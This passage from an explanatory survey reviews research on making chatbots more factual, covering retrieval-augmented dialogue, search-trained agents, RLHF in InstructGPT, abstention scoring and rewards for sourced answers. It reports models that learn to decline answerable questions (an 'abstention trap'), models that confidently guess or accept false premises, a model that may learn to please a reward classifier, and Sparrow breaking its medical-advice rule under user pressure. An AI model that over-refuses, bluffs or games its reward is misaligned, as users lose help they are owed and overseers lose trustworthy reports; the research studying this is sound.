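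Shuster and colleagues also tried *RAG-Turn*, which searches separately for different turns of the conversation to keep each passage relevant to a particular turn and stop one topic from dominating the search. In the main experiments, it ran one search for the latest message and another for everything before it. One version mixes the passages within each turn and then across turns as it writes each token. Another writes a candidate reply for each turn and keeps the one that scores best overall. Searching on the latest message alone made the replies clearly worse.

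### Measuring the use of knowledge

The F1 score measures the word overlap between a chatbot's reply and the human wizard's. The wizard wrote that Henry was good and is a retired French professional footballer. By a simple count, BART's reply scores 37 because it shares words like "he", "was" and "is", even though it gives the wrong country and a birth year 46 years too early. RAG-Token's correct reply scores only 41.

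Shuster and colleagues therefore introduced *Knowledge F1*, which is calculated the same way but against the source sentence the wizard had clicked. On topics seen in training, adding search raised BART's ordinary F1 only from 21.0 to 22.5, but raised its Knowledge F1 from 17.7 to 26.0. The wizards' own replies have a Knowledge F1 of only 35.9, because people rephrase the source and add their own remarks.

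Knowledge F1 also predicted the human judgments better than ordinary F1 did. Across the nine systems people rated, its correlation with the rate of false content was −0.95, compared with −0.55. One very inaccurate system, BART without search, probably accounts for much of the −0.95 correlation. Knowledge F1 also has the usual weakness of word-overlap metrics, and a true fact from a different passage adds almost nothing to the score.

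### How often the replies were false

For the human evaluation, Shuster and colleagues took 100 replies from each system, all on unseen topics. The judges, who were researchers from the same lab, saw the conversation, the wizard's reply, the sentence it was based on, and the retrieved passage that shared the most words with the system's reply. They then judged whether the system's reply made sense, whether it was engaging, whether some of it was knowledgeable and correct, and whether some of it was false or a muddle of ideas. Shuster and colleagues call this last category hallucination. The category is about whether a reply is true, so "I love him too!" does not count, although Dziri and colleagues would have counted it as unsupported.

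| System | Passages | Engaging | Some correct knowledge | Some false content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, no search | – | 85.5% | 34.1% | 68.2% |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 71.2% | 94.9% | 9.6% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 77.4% | 93.2% | 17.0% |
| RAG-Turn (best candidate) | 5 | 85.0% | 94.0% | 21.0% |
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 78.0% | 96.1% | 7.9% |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 81.4% | 81.4% | 19.8% |

The share of replies with false content fell from 68.2% for BART to 7.9% for FiD-RAG with five passages. The judges were colleagues of the people who built the systems, and they could presumably recognize BART's replies because those came without a retrieved passage. That could have affected borderline judgments, but it is unlikely to explain a difference of 60 percentage points. Engagingness dropped from 85.5% to 78.0%, which could be due to chance with 100 replies per system.

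When FiD-RAG read 25 passages instead of five, its rate of false content rose to 19.8%. Its engagingness was 81.4%, too close to the earlier 78.0% to count as an improvement. Izacard and Grave had found that more passages helped with answering questions, where most passages either contain the answer or don't. In a conversation, 25 passages may contain dozens of facts about similar people and events, any of which could fit, so the model has more facts to mix up. The problem would not have shown up in the usual automatic measures, perplexity and ordinary F1, which both improved on unseen topics with 25 passages. But Knowledge F1 fell from 25.5 to 22.3, and to 16.6 with 100 passages.

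RAG-Sequence, which considers each passage separately, produced less false content than RAG-Token, as the example with Vieira's page suggests. But FiD-RAG reads its passages together and did best of all with five, so a model can combine passages without mixing them up if there are only a few.

A larger model did not make better use of the passages. When Shuster and colleagues replaced BART with BlenderBot, a chatbot from the same lab, the version with about 3 billion parameters had a lower Knowledge F1 than the one with 90 million. They suggest that the larger model may have relied on its conversational fluency instead of the source.

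FiD-RAG's reply about Thierry Henry gave the right birth year and said he was the current manager of the French club Monaco. This was true when the researchers' copy of Wikipedia was made, but Henry had since left the job. The reply was therefore faithful to its source but false. To avoid such mistakes, the system needs a newer source.

### Searching the live web

A dialogue system can get newer sources by using an ordinary search engine. In *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation*, Komeili, Shuster and Weston (2021) trained one model to turn the conversation into a search query and another to write a reply from the results. The query went to Microsoft's Bing, and the second model used Fusion-in-Decoder to read five of the pages Bing returned. To train both models, they collected Wizard of the Internet, a dataset of 9,633 conversations in which the person playing the wizard could search the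 web. The wizards searched on 85% of their turns, and only about 9% of the searches led to Wikipedia.

Paid workers then chatted with the system and with a version that could not search. They marked 5.3% of the searching system's replies as factually incorrect, against 7.1% for the other, but with about 750 replies from each, the difference could be due to chance. They also found the searching system more knowledgeable and more engaging. The 7.1% is surprisingly low. The version that could not search was BART without a source, which Shuster and colleagues had also tested, and their judges found false content in 68.2% of its replies on Wizard of Wikipedia topics. The two studies used different conversations and training data, but they also used different judges. Shuster and colleagues' judges were researchers with relevant source text on screen, while the paid workers marked replies in the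 middle of a chat and probably missed many errors.

Searching also brought new kinds of mistakes. In one conversation, the system mixed up facts from its sources and credited Bruno Mars with working on Cardi B's song "Bodak Yellow", when the two had worked together on other songs. In another, it left a venue's name out of its query, so the search could not find the venue. Sometimes it found the right page but still gave a vague reply.

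Facebook AI Research built this search method into BlenderBot 2, a chatbot it released in July 2021. *Blender Bot 2.0* (2021) presents it as the first chatbot to combine web search with a long-term memory of its conversations. According to *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (2022), it had 2.7 billion parameters and used a separate 400-million-parameter model to write the search queries. OpenAI's WebGPT, also from 2021, searched the web too, but answered questions instead of holding conversations.

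BlenderBot 2 tended to muddle facts or ignore what it had found. Its successor SeeKeR, which Shuster, Komeili and colleagues (2022) describe in *Language Models that Seek for Knowledge*, addressed this by dividing the work into three steps. A single model writes a search query, copies the most relevant sentence or phrase from the results, and then writes a reply from that text. The second step restores a useful feature of Wizard of Wikipedia, a visible source text for each reply.

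Paid workers judged about 800 replies from each system:

| System | Knowledgeable | Factually incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 1, no search | 36.2% | 9.1% |
| BlenderBot 2 | 27.9% | 4.2% |
| SeeKeR | 46.5% | 3.9% |

BlenderBot 2 made fewer errors than its predecessor but also conveyed less knowledge, and a chatbot can lower its error rate by stating fewer facts. SeeKeR conveyed much more knowledge than BlenderBot 2 at about the same error rate, so its result is better evidence that reading from a source makes replies more accurate.

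### Learning when to search

SeeKeR follows its three steps in a fixed order, but current assistants can decide whether to search, what to search for and whether to search again after reading the results. Their makers disclose little about how they train assistants to do this. Lupart, Aliannejadi and Kanoulas (2025), in *ChatR1*, note that the search products of companies such as OpenAI, Google and Perplexity are closed, and that outsiders cannot tell whether a model is reasoning about its searches or following a fixed series of steps. Published research shows how such training can work.

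The simplest way to have a model search is to describe the search tool in its instructions and leave the model unchanged. Another is to train the model to imitate examples of good searching, but *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) points out that such examples are expensive to collect. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) instead used reinforcement learning, with no examples of how to search. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes Search-R1 as fundamentally different from relying on instructions, because the model learns when to search, what to search for and how often.

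The model first writes out some reasoning. If it lacks a fact, it writes a query between two special markers. The software detects the markers, pauses the model, runs the search and inserts the results into the text. The model then continues from the longer text and can search again, until it gives its final answer or reaches a limit on the number of steps.

The training goal has the same form as in RLHF, a reward minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. But a simple rule replaces the reward model, giving one point if the final answer matches the known correct answer and zero otherwise. In one version, the model attempts each question several times. If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25, and training makes the steps in those two more likely and those in the other six less likely. If the model tended to search before answering in the successful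 attempts, it learns to search on similar questions. Training leaves out tokens from the search engine, since the model did not write them and should not learn to produce them.

Jin and colleagues tested two small models on seven sets of questions. Compared with standard retrieval methods, the training raised the larger model's scores by 41% and the smaller model's by 20%.

Newer systems use the same basic method. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes an agent that first imitates examples of searching and then practises on about 2,000 questions that each require several facts. The agent loses reward for redundant searches. Such a penalty saves time and money, but if it is too strong, it could teach a model to answer from memory when it should search.

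These methods mostly train on single questions with short answers. Lupart and colleagues extended them to conversations, where a search may fail because the query repeats an unclear phrase like "his songs". Their datasets include users' messages that people rewrote to make sense on their own, such as "Which Elvis Presley song is your favorite?" The model receives extra reward if one of its queries resembles the rewritten message. On conversations that often change topic, this raised the F1 score of a model with 3 billion parameters from 24.4 to 29.4. On a corrected version of Wizard of Wikipedia, the model scored 19.2, barely above the 18.6 of a similar model that was trained by imitation and could not search.

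The main reward in this training is also F1, so an answer with the wrong closing time for the museum would still receive most of it. Search-R1's reward rule is stricter about the answer but does not depend on how the model reached it. A correct answer is rewarded even if the model recalled it from its weights and ignored every page it found, so the training rewards factual answers without requiring them to be faithful to the retrieved pages.

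## The case for training chatbots on human approval

Search-R1's reward requires questions with short, known answers, but much of what people ask chatbots doesn't fit that form. When Ouyang and colleagues sorted the requests that OpenAI's customers had sent to early versions of InstructGPT, 45.6% asked the model to write something, 11.2% asked for ideas and 8.4% were chat. Only 8.7% asked for a summary, an extract or an answer based on a supplied text. Advice on changing careers may contain a dozen factual claims, but a chatbot can rarely copy that advice from a single passage.

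Supporters of preference-based training argue that people can recognize a good reply even when they couldn't have written it or stated a rule for it. OpenAI co-founder John Schulman said on the podcast Talk RL that a programmer can write code to score a simulated task, but most real uses need people to judge what the model did.

They also expect the training to make models more honest, because people value honesty. The 2024 paper *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* hypothesizes that honesty is implicit in what people value, so a model trained on their judgments can learn it. Developers can also tell judges directly to favor honest answers. In their final evaluation, Ouyang and colleagues told judges that a model asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail should point out that she didn't, rather than reply that the reason is unclear.

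### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

OpenAI has long since replaced InstructGPT, but the paper reports results for each stage of training, so readers can separate the effects of imitation from those of RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. They hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly for how closely their rankings of replies matched the researchers' own.

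The models first learned to imitate good answers to about 13,000 prompts. Judges then ranked four to nine replies to each of another 33,000 prompts, which gave up to 36 pairs per prompt for training the reward model. Reinforcement learning then used 31,000 prompts. The final version, InstructGPT, also continued training to predict ordinary text during this last stage, because reinforcement learning alone had made the models worse at some standard tests.

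In 85% of comparisons, judges preferred the largest InstructGPT's replies to the largest GPT-3's. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT's replies to the largest GPT-3's. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that similar training at Anthropic improved results on almost all their language tests.

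### What imitation did and what RLHF did

Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. A model can score well on truth by answering "I have no comment", so the test also counts answers that are both true and informative. The table shows the results for the largest models, as graded by other models trained for the purpose.

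| Training so far | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4% | 25.1% |
| Imitation | 51.5% | 27.1% |
| Imitation, then RLHF | 75.5% | 75.2% |
| The same with ordinary text mixed in (InstructGPT) | 71.2% | 68.9% |

Imitation made many more answers true, but nearly all the gain came from answers that said nothing useful. RLHF produced the large gain in answers that were both true and informative. The smaller models gained less, and human graders rated the smallest InstructGPT slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. OpenAI's post announcing the models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), gives combined results for all sizes of 22.4% for GPT-3, 20.6% after imitation and 41.3% for InstructGPT.

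Imitation helped more when a request came with a text. Judges checked whether replies to customers' requests contained information missing from the supplied text, which is hallucination in the source-based sense. Ouyang and colleagues report that the rate fell from 41% for GPT-3 to 21% for InstructGPT. OpenAI's chart gives a slightly lower rate for InstructGPT, 17.2%, and a rate of 7.8% after the imitation stage alone. Imitation therefore accounts for the whole improvement, and RLHF undid part of it. One possible reason is that the people who wrote the example answers kept to the text, while the judges in the RLHF stage were told to put helpfulness first and may have rewarded fuller replies.

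Results were similar on SQuADv2, a reading test in which some questions can't be answered from the passage. The largest GPT-3 had an F1 score of 64.3, which fell to 57.7 after imitation training and 43.7 after RLHF. Mixing ordinary text into the RLHF training brought the score back up to 59.9. F1 penalizes extra words, so some of the drop may come from longer answers.

The judges' preference for cautious answers had mixed effects. When Ouyang and colleagues told the largest InstructGPT to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain, 81.5% of its answers were true, against 57.0% for GPT-3 with the same instruction. But only 49.4% of InstructGPT's answers were both true and informative. The effect also depended on the rest of the prompt. When six sample questions and answers came after the instruction, only 61.0% of InstructGPT's answers were true.

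InstructGPT could also hedge on simple questions and accept false premises. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged because they had told judges to reward humility. But when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it answered that "some experts" believe a sock helps the brain come out of its meditative state.

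### Schulman's argument against relying on imitation

In a talk released in April 2023, Schulman argued that imitation can teach a model to make things up and that reinforcement learning can correct this. The same month, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg set out the argument in more detail in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023), applying it to questions that a model has to answer from its weights.

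Suppose developers train a model to imitate the correct answer to "When was this violinist born?" If the weights already hold the date, the model learns to answer such questions by recalling what it has stored. If they don't, it may simply memorize this one date, which does no harm. But it may also learn to produce a plausible date whenever someone asks for one. The developers can't leave out the harmful examples because they don't know which facts the model has stored.

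Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training data doesn't solve the problem, because the person writing them has to guess which facts the model lacks. A wrong guess teaches the model to decline questions it could have answered. The same thing happens when developers train one model to imitate another's answers, since the two models have usually stored different facts.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives a score for each. Dates it has stored tend to score well, and dates it has made up tend to score badly. If the model's internal state differs between the two cases, training can teach it to answer in the first and decline in the second. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier evidence that such a difference shows up both in a model's internal activity and in its replies when asked how sure it is.

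Goldberg sees two practical difficulties. Developers can't reward a model for saying "I don't know" if it never says it, so they may first need to teach the phrase by imitation. The model may then overuse it.

A commenter on Goldberg's post objected that InstructGPT's results show the opposite, since the models trained only by imitation made up less than those that also had RLHF. But that result comes from tasks that supply a text, where Goldberg expects imitation to work well because the example answer depends on the text rather than on what the model has stored. TruthfulQA is a better test of Goldberg's argument, and RLHF did much better on it. It is still imperfect, because it asks about popular misconceptions, for which the model has probably seen the right answer, and because imitation made the largest model more evasive rather than more assertive.

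Another reader pointed out that if training changes all of a model's weights, the model may simply learn the new facts. Kalai and colleagues cite a more direct test by Zorik Gekhman and colleagues (2024), who trained models on facts that were new to the models. Hallucinations became less common at first, then more common as training continued. This supports Schulman's concern, though it also suggests that a little imitation does no damage.

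### When a guess is worth making

How often a model should decline depends on how the scoring treats wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

$$p \cdot 1 - (1-p)\,c.$$

This is more than zero, the score for declining, only when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

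When c is 0, a guess is worthwhile if it has any chance of being right. When c is 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and this threshold rises to 75% when c is 3 and 90% when c is 9.

In RLHF, the reward model's scores imply a value for c. If a right answer scores 2, "I don't know" scores 1 and a wrong answer scores −1, then a right answer gains one point over declining and a wrong answer loses two, so c is 2 and the threshold is about 67%. If judges dislike "I don't know" so much that it scores −1, the same as a wrong answer, c is zero and the model learns to guess.

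Most standard tests also set c at zero, and Kalai and colleagues blame this for much of the guessing by finished chatbots. The problem remains when a chatbot can search, because a guess still scores better than "I don't know" when the search finds nothing.

In a post on the OpenAI site, Kalai and colleagues compare two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last three columns below show each model's points per 100 questions for different values of c.

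| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |

On accuracy alone, the older o4-mini scores slightly higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini, although it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of only 0.05 points per wrong answer would reverse the order. But under the stricter scoring, with c at 1, gpt-5-thinking-mini would have done better to decline every question, because it was right on only 46% of those it answered.

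Some exams for people deduct points for wrong answers, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues propose doing the same for language models and stating the rule in each question. The instructions would give the penalty for a wrong answer and tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds the matching threshold, such as 75%. (For 75%, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.) Stating the threshold lets a single model adapt to each penalty, whereas with a hidden threshold, how often a model should decline to answer depends on a penalty it isn't given. Researchers can then check whether a model adapts by comparing its answers at different thresholds.

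They want this scoring used in the popular tests that developers already compete on, such as the programming test SWE-bench. Separate hallucination tests exist, but developers have little reason to raise a model's score on them if that lowers its scores on other tests.

### Training with a penalty for wrong answers

Researchers have since used similar scoring during training. *TIAR* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Wei and colleagues, who reduced hallucination rates by 19.1% by setting separate rewards for right answers, wrong answers and declining to answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. First training the models to imitate examples of declining could also help if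 done carefully, much as Goldberg had suggested.

The reward is hard to set, however, because a model can learn to decline too often. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" that occurs early in training on Natural Questions. The training method, like one version of Search-R1, compares several attempts at each question and rates each attempt by how many standard deviations its score is above or below the group's average. Suppose that two of eight attempts decline and six are wrong. The two that declined are 1.73 standard deviations above the average, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.1 points or 9. On such questions the size of the penalty makes no difference, and training always pushes the model towards declining. Early on, when the model gets few questions right, it may stop trying to answer before it has found the answers it could have given. Once all eight attempts decline,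 their scores are identical and the model learns nothing from them. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) also addresses this kind of collapse and proposes a fix.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) addresses the problem in models that search. Its method estimates the model's chance of answering each question correctly and sets the reward for declining to one minus that chance. If the model has an 80% chance, declining earns 0.2 points and an attempt earns 0.8 on average. If it has a 10% chance, declining earns 0.9 and an attempt averages 0.1. The method lowers the reward for declining if the model starts declining too often.

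A model trained with one fixed penalty learns only one confidence threshold, which may suit a trivia game but not a medical question. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) therefore trains a single model to follow whatever confidence target it is given, as Kalai and colleagues had proposed for tests. The model largely kept its general abilities, and its confidence matched its accuracy about as well as with competing methods.

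These results support the second half of Schulman's argument, that reinforcement can teach a model to use its own uncertainty. They are weaker evidence about human approval, because the rewards came from checking answers against known correct ones.

### Judges have to recognize wrong answers

*Truthful AI* (2021) states the condition plainly: if feedback reliably penalizes falsehoods, a model may learn to be truthful, but people may label a false statement as true when it is complex and hard to evaluate. The threshold formula shows how much this matters. Suppose that judges always recognize right answers but catch only a fraction d of the wrong ones, and give the rest full marks. Answering then pays whenever

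$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{d\,(1+c)}.$$

If c is 3 and the judges catch every error, the threshold is 75%, as before. If they catch half of the errors, it falls to 50%. If they catch a quarter, it falls to zero, and the model learns to guess every time even though the judges punish each error they notice. Developers could raise the penalty, but they would need to know what share of errors the judges miss, and that share varies by subject.

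Schulman (2023) describes the same weakness in *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which presents RLHF as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what developers want and what they get. On Talk RL, he said he worried more about consistent biases, such as a common preference for longer answers, than about random disagreement between judges. He also recalled that the judges for WebGPT, OpenAI's web-searching model, often knew nothing about the science or history in the answers they were comparing. He said they would have found it very hard to judge those answers without the citations.

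## The case for rewarding sourced and checked answers

Grounding and preference training could each make up for a weakness in the other. Someone who doesn't know whether a claim is true can often tell whether a quoted passage supports it, so a source makes an answer easier to judge. A reward can also teach a model to keep to its source. Neither the training of the Wizard of Wikipedia models nor Search-R1's reward checked whether the model did this. Several research groups have therefore rewarded answers that come with evidence or pass a fact check.

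Evidence also changes when a model benefits from guessing. If judges deduct three points for each error they notice but catch only a quarter of errors, the model gains by guessing every time. If a quoted source lets them catch three quarters, the confidence threshold for answering rises from zero to 1 − 1/(0.75 × 4), or about 67%.

### Judges who can see the evidence

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only web browser. At each step the model read a summary that included the question and part of the current page, then wrote a command, such as one to search Bing, follow a link, scroll or quote. The quote command saved an extract with the page's title and domain name. After browsing, the model received the question and the saved extracts and wrote a paragraph-length answer.

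People using the same browser first answered about 6,000 questions for the model to imitate. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Judges then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers. They saw the references behind each answer and considered its accuracy, coherence and usefulness, but the reward model learned only from their overall verdicts. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one the reward model scored highest.

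In 56% of comparisons, judges preferred that version's answers to those of the people it had imitated, which imitation alone would probably not achieve. A separate group of judges, who saw no references, preferred its answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Neither figure measures accuracy, and Nakano and colleagues did not measure the rate of hallucination directly because judges found subtle errors hard to spot. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true and 54% were both true and informative, which was better than GPT-3's results. But WebGPT sometimes relied on poor sources. For example, it wrote in one answer that people can make a wish come true "by the power of thought".

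WebGPT's judges had to combine several qualities into one verdict. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) asked judges about the evidence separately in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. Their system, DeepMind's GopherCite, passed each question to Google Search and wrote an answer with one quotation from a page it found. The software could restrict the model to exact quotations. Judges saw two answers with their quotations and marked whether each answer was a *plausible* reply to the question and whether its quotation *supported* it, meaning that the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. Then they chose the answer they preferred.

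Checking both whether an answer is a plausible reply and whether its quotation supports it reveals faults that either check alone would miss. When a user asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that strawberries are the only fruit that do. The quotation supported this claim, but the claim doesn't explain why the seeds are there. When a user asked on what day the pubs ran dry in a certain poem, GopherCite gave a plausible date that didn't appear in the verse it quoted.

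Menick and colleagues trained a reward model on 33,242 rated pairs and used it for reinforcement learning and for picking the best of several candidate answers. The table shows how often judges found the answers plausible and supported for 115 factual questions from Natural Questions and 121 from Explain Like I'm Five.

| Training and selection | Factual questions | Requests for explanations |
|---|---|---|
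| Imitation, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Imitation, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (factual) or 16 (explanations) | 74.8% | 66.9% |

Picking the best candidate helped more than reinforcement learning. On factual questions, it raised the imitation-trained model's score to 80.0%, close to the 83.5% that judges gave human answers paired with Wikipedia paragraphs. Reinforcement learning had no clear advantage on these questions once the system could choose among 64 candidates. Menick and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had made the candidates too similar.

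The reward model's score was also useful for deciding when the system should say "I don't know". When GopherCite declined the 30% of questions with the lowest scores, more than 90% of its remaining factual answers and more than 80% of its explanations were plausible and supported.

But a supported answer can still be false. On TruthfulQA, judges found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported. When judges saw the same answers without the quotations and compared them with the test's reference answers, they rated 22.2% both true and informative. The original Gopher model, which had no search, scored 21.2%. The share of true answers fell from 31.0% with Gopher to 22.4% with GopherCite, perhaps partly because GopherCite almost always gave a definite answer.

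When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page containing the company's slogan. Requiring a quotation encourages this kind of mistake, because few web pages state that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so there is little to quote in support of the true answer. When asked about the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, GopherCite could quote an article debunking it, and answered correctly.

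Google's LaMDA checked its draft replies before sending them. To train it to do this, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (*LaMDA*, 2022) had crowdworkers look up any claims in its statements that went beyond common knowledge, then rewrite the statements with sources. The model learned to imitate both the searches and the rewriting, so this part of its training used no preference comparisons. In one conversation, its draft said the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired Miró, although he was active until the late 1960s and her first solo exhibitions were in the early 1970s. The search results didn't support the claim, so the model replaced it with a linked statement that Gascoigne had practiced Japanese flower arrangement before turning to sculpture.

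Crowdworkers checked LaMDA's replies at 784 points in conversations on various topics. Known sources supported 73.2% of the replies that made claims about the outside world, and 65% of the replies that needed a link had one. People who could use the same kind of search tools did much better. LaMDA's results support teaching a model to check its claims, but they don't show whether rewarding it for checking would work better than imitation.

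Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, collected preferences about sourced replies in conversation. Their chatbot, DeepMind's Sparrow, could choose whether to search. Judges first decided whether the user's message called for a search. They then saw four replies, two of which came with an extract from a web page, and marked whether each was plausible. They also marked whether the extract supported the reply or, if there was no extract, whether facts from the internet could support it. They then picked the best of the four, and these choices trained the reward model to recognise when evidence was useful as well as which evidence was good. Sparrow's decisions about when to show evidence later matched the judges' around 90% of the time.

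When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual reply, judges found the reply plausible and supported 78% of the time. As with GopherCite, most of the gain came from using reward models to choose among candidate replies. Choosing from eight candidates raised the figure for an imitation-trained version from 57% to 76%. Reinforcement learning added another two points, which is within the margin of error.

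The judges behind the 78% figure did not check the replies against other sources, so it doesn't measure accuracy. Some of the researchers therefore fact-checked 100 conversations with Sparrow and 100 with a version that had only written instructions and could not search. They rated 63% of Sparrow's replies as fully true, compared with 44% of the other version's, and about 80% of Sparrow's as at least mostly true. This is more direct evidence about accuracy than the judgments of support, but the raters had helped build the system, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of searching from that of training.

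Training made Sparrow better at following most of its rules when users tried to make it break them, but not the rule against giving medical advice. Glaese and colleagues suspect this is partly because Sparrow often found convincing web pages to support such advice.

### Automatic checks against the source

Human comparisons are expensive, but when a dialogue model is given a known source, a program can do part of the checking. In *reinforcement learning for factual consistency* (RLFC), a classifier estimates whether the source entails the reply, meaning that the reply must be true if the source is. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factual Consistency for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Systems via Knowledge Enhancement and Alignment*, trained the classifier on three datasets of replies that people had labeled for consistency with a source. They then used its score as the reward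 for training GPT-2 models, with the usual penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

The models wrote replies for Wizard of Wikipedia and for the film conversations that Zhou and colleagues had collected. Xue and colleagues gave the models the right source sentence each time, so the experiment tested only whether the replies were faithful to it. On Wizard of Wikipedia, human raters found 65% of replies from the large GPT-2 model factually correct before RLFC and 69% after it. The raters judged only 100 replies from each version, so the difference could be due to chance.

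The automatic scores also improved, but some of them are weak evidence. One consistency score rose from 40.2 to 44.4, but its classifier was trained on the same datasets as the reward. A high score could partly mean that the model had learned to write replies that this kind of classifier rates highly. Another measure, Q², generates questions about a reply and compares the reply's answers with those in the source. It rose from 76.1 to 80.3, which is better evidence because Q² works differently from the reward.

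Xue and colleagues also tried adding extra layers to the model and training them mainly on names, dates and other entities that the reply should take from the source. Combining these layers with RLFC raised the human rating to 74%. With RLFC alone, the medium-sized model's word overlap with the human wizard's reply fell from 60.8 to 59.3, and Xue and colleagues acknowledge that RLFC by itself does not fully preserve dialogue quality. In the human evaluation of the large model, however, fluency and coherence did not decline.

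A reply can be consistent with its source and still fail to answer the user. *Blending Reward Functions via Few Expert Demonstrations for Faithful and Accurate Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* (2023) describes a reward that combines a reply's similarity to the source with its similarity to a human-written reply. An expert compared 25 pairs of replies for each of two datasets. The researchers then tried different weightings of the two measures and kept the one whose scores agreed best with the expert's choices.

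This takes far fewer comparisons than the thousands a reward model normally needs, but it did not reproduce the expert's judgment well. The best weights differed greatly between the two datasets (0.04 and 0.92), and their scores correlated only weakly with the expert's choices (0.23 and 0.29). With 25 comparisons, correlations this small could easily arise by chance.

The reward still helped on MultiDoc2Dial, a dataset of conversations based on long documents such as official guidance. One user asked whether people over 18 can drive unsupervised with a learner permit. According to the source, permit holders of any age must be supervised. A model trained only by imitation began with "Yes" and then explained that a supervising driver must be present. A model rewarded only for similarity to the source wrongly replied "Yes". The model with the blended reward answered "No" and gave the rule. Over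 the whole test set, its replies became closer to the human replies and slightly closer to the source.

On FaithDial, a corrected version of Wizard of Wikipedia, the model learned to copy instead. Its word overlap with the source rose from 75.5 to 94.7, while its replies moved slightly further from what people had written. In one conversation, a user who hoped to become an accountant wanted to know more about accounting. A person had replied only that accounting has been called the "language of business". The model reproduced nearly the whole source sentence, including its list of investors, creditors, management and regulators. Such a reply is faithful, but it gives the user little that reading the source would not.

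A more accurate reward model would not necessarily prevent this kind of problem. For comparison, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish human replies from those of the imitation-trained model, and it was right 96% of the time on FaithDial. But when they used the classifier as the reward, overlap with the source fell from 75.5 to 52.1, and the replies became less like the human ones. They suspect that the classifier had learned superficial clues that let it recognize the model's old replies but not identify which new ones were good.

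### Rewarding facts when the reply has no source

Developers can also use sources only during training. The finished chatbot then answers from its weights, but fact checks have influenced which answers it is likely to give. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Katherine Tian and colleagues (2023) broke replies into atomic claims, or single checkable statements, and compared them with Wikipedia. In each preference pair for DPO, the preferred reply was the one with the larger share of supported claims. They also tested a version that used the model's own confidence in each claim instead of a reference text.

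*FLAME* (2024), by Sheng-Chieh Lin and colleagues, traces some errors to both usual stages of training. Imitating human answers can teach a model to state facts it has not learned, as Schulman had argued. A reward that favors long, detailed answers leads the model to add more claims, including false ones. FLAME therefore uses the model's own answers as examples when a request calls for facts, and keeps the reward for factuality separate from the reward for following instructions.

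A simpler approach is to correct the preference data. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a version of DPO called *F-DPO*. The paper gives the example of two replies to a question about the capital of Australia. One confidently names Sydney, the country's "largest and most iconic city", and the other just gives the right answer, Canberra. If a judge prefers the first reply, ordinary DPO makes "Sydney" more likely.

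F-DPO gives each reply a label, h, which is 0 if the reply is factual and 1 if it is not. Δh is the rejected reply's label minus the preferred reply's label. Here the preferred reply is false and the rejected one is true, so Δh is 0 − 1 = −1. A negative Δh means the preferred reply is the less factual one, so F-DPO swaps the two. Canberra becomes the preferred answer and Δh becomes 1.

The training loss for the pair is then

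$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m - \lambda\,\Delta h)\big).$$

m measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred reply, as the change in the log odds of the preferred reply over the rejected one since training began. Ordinary DPO has the same loss without the term λΔh. This term is zero when both replies are factual or neither is, so F-DPO then follows the original preference, as DPO does.

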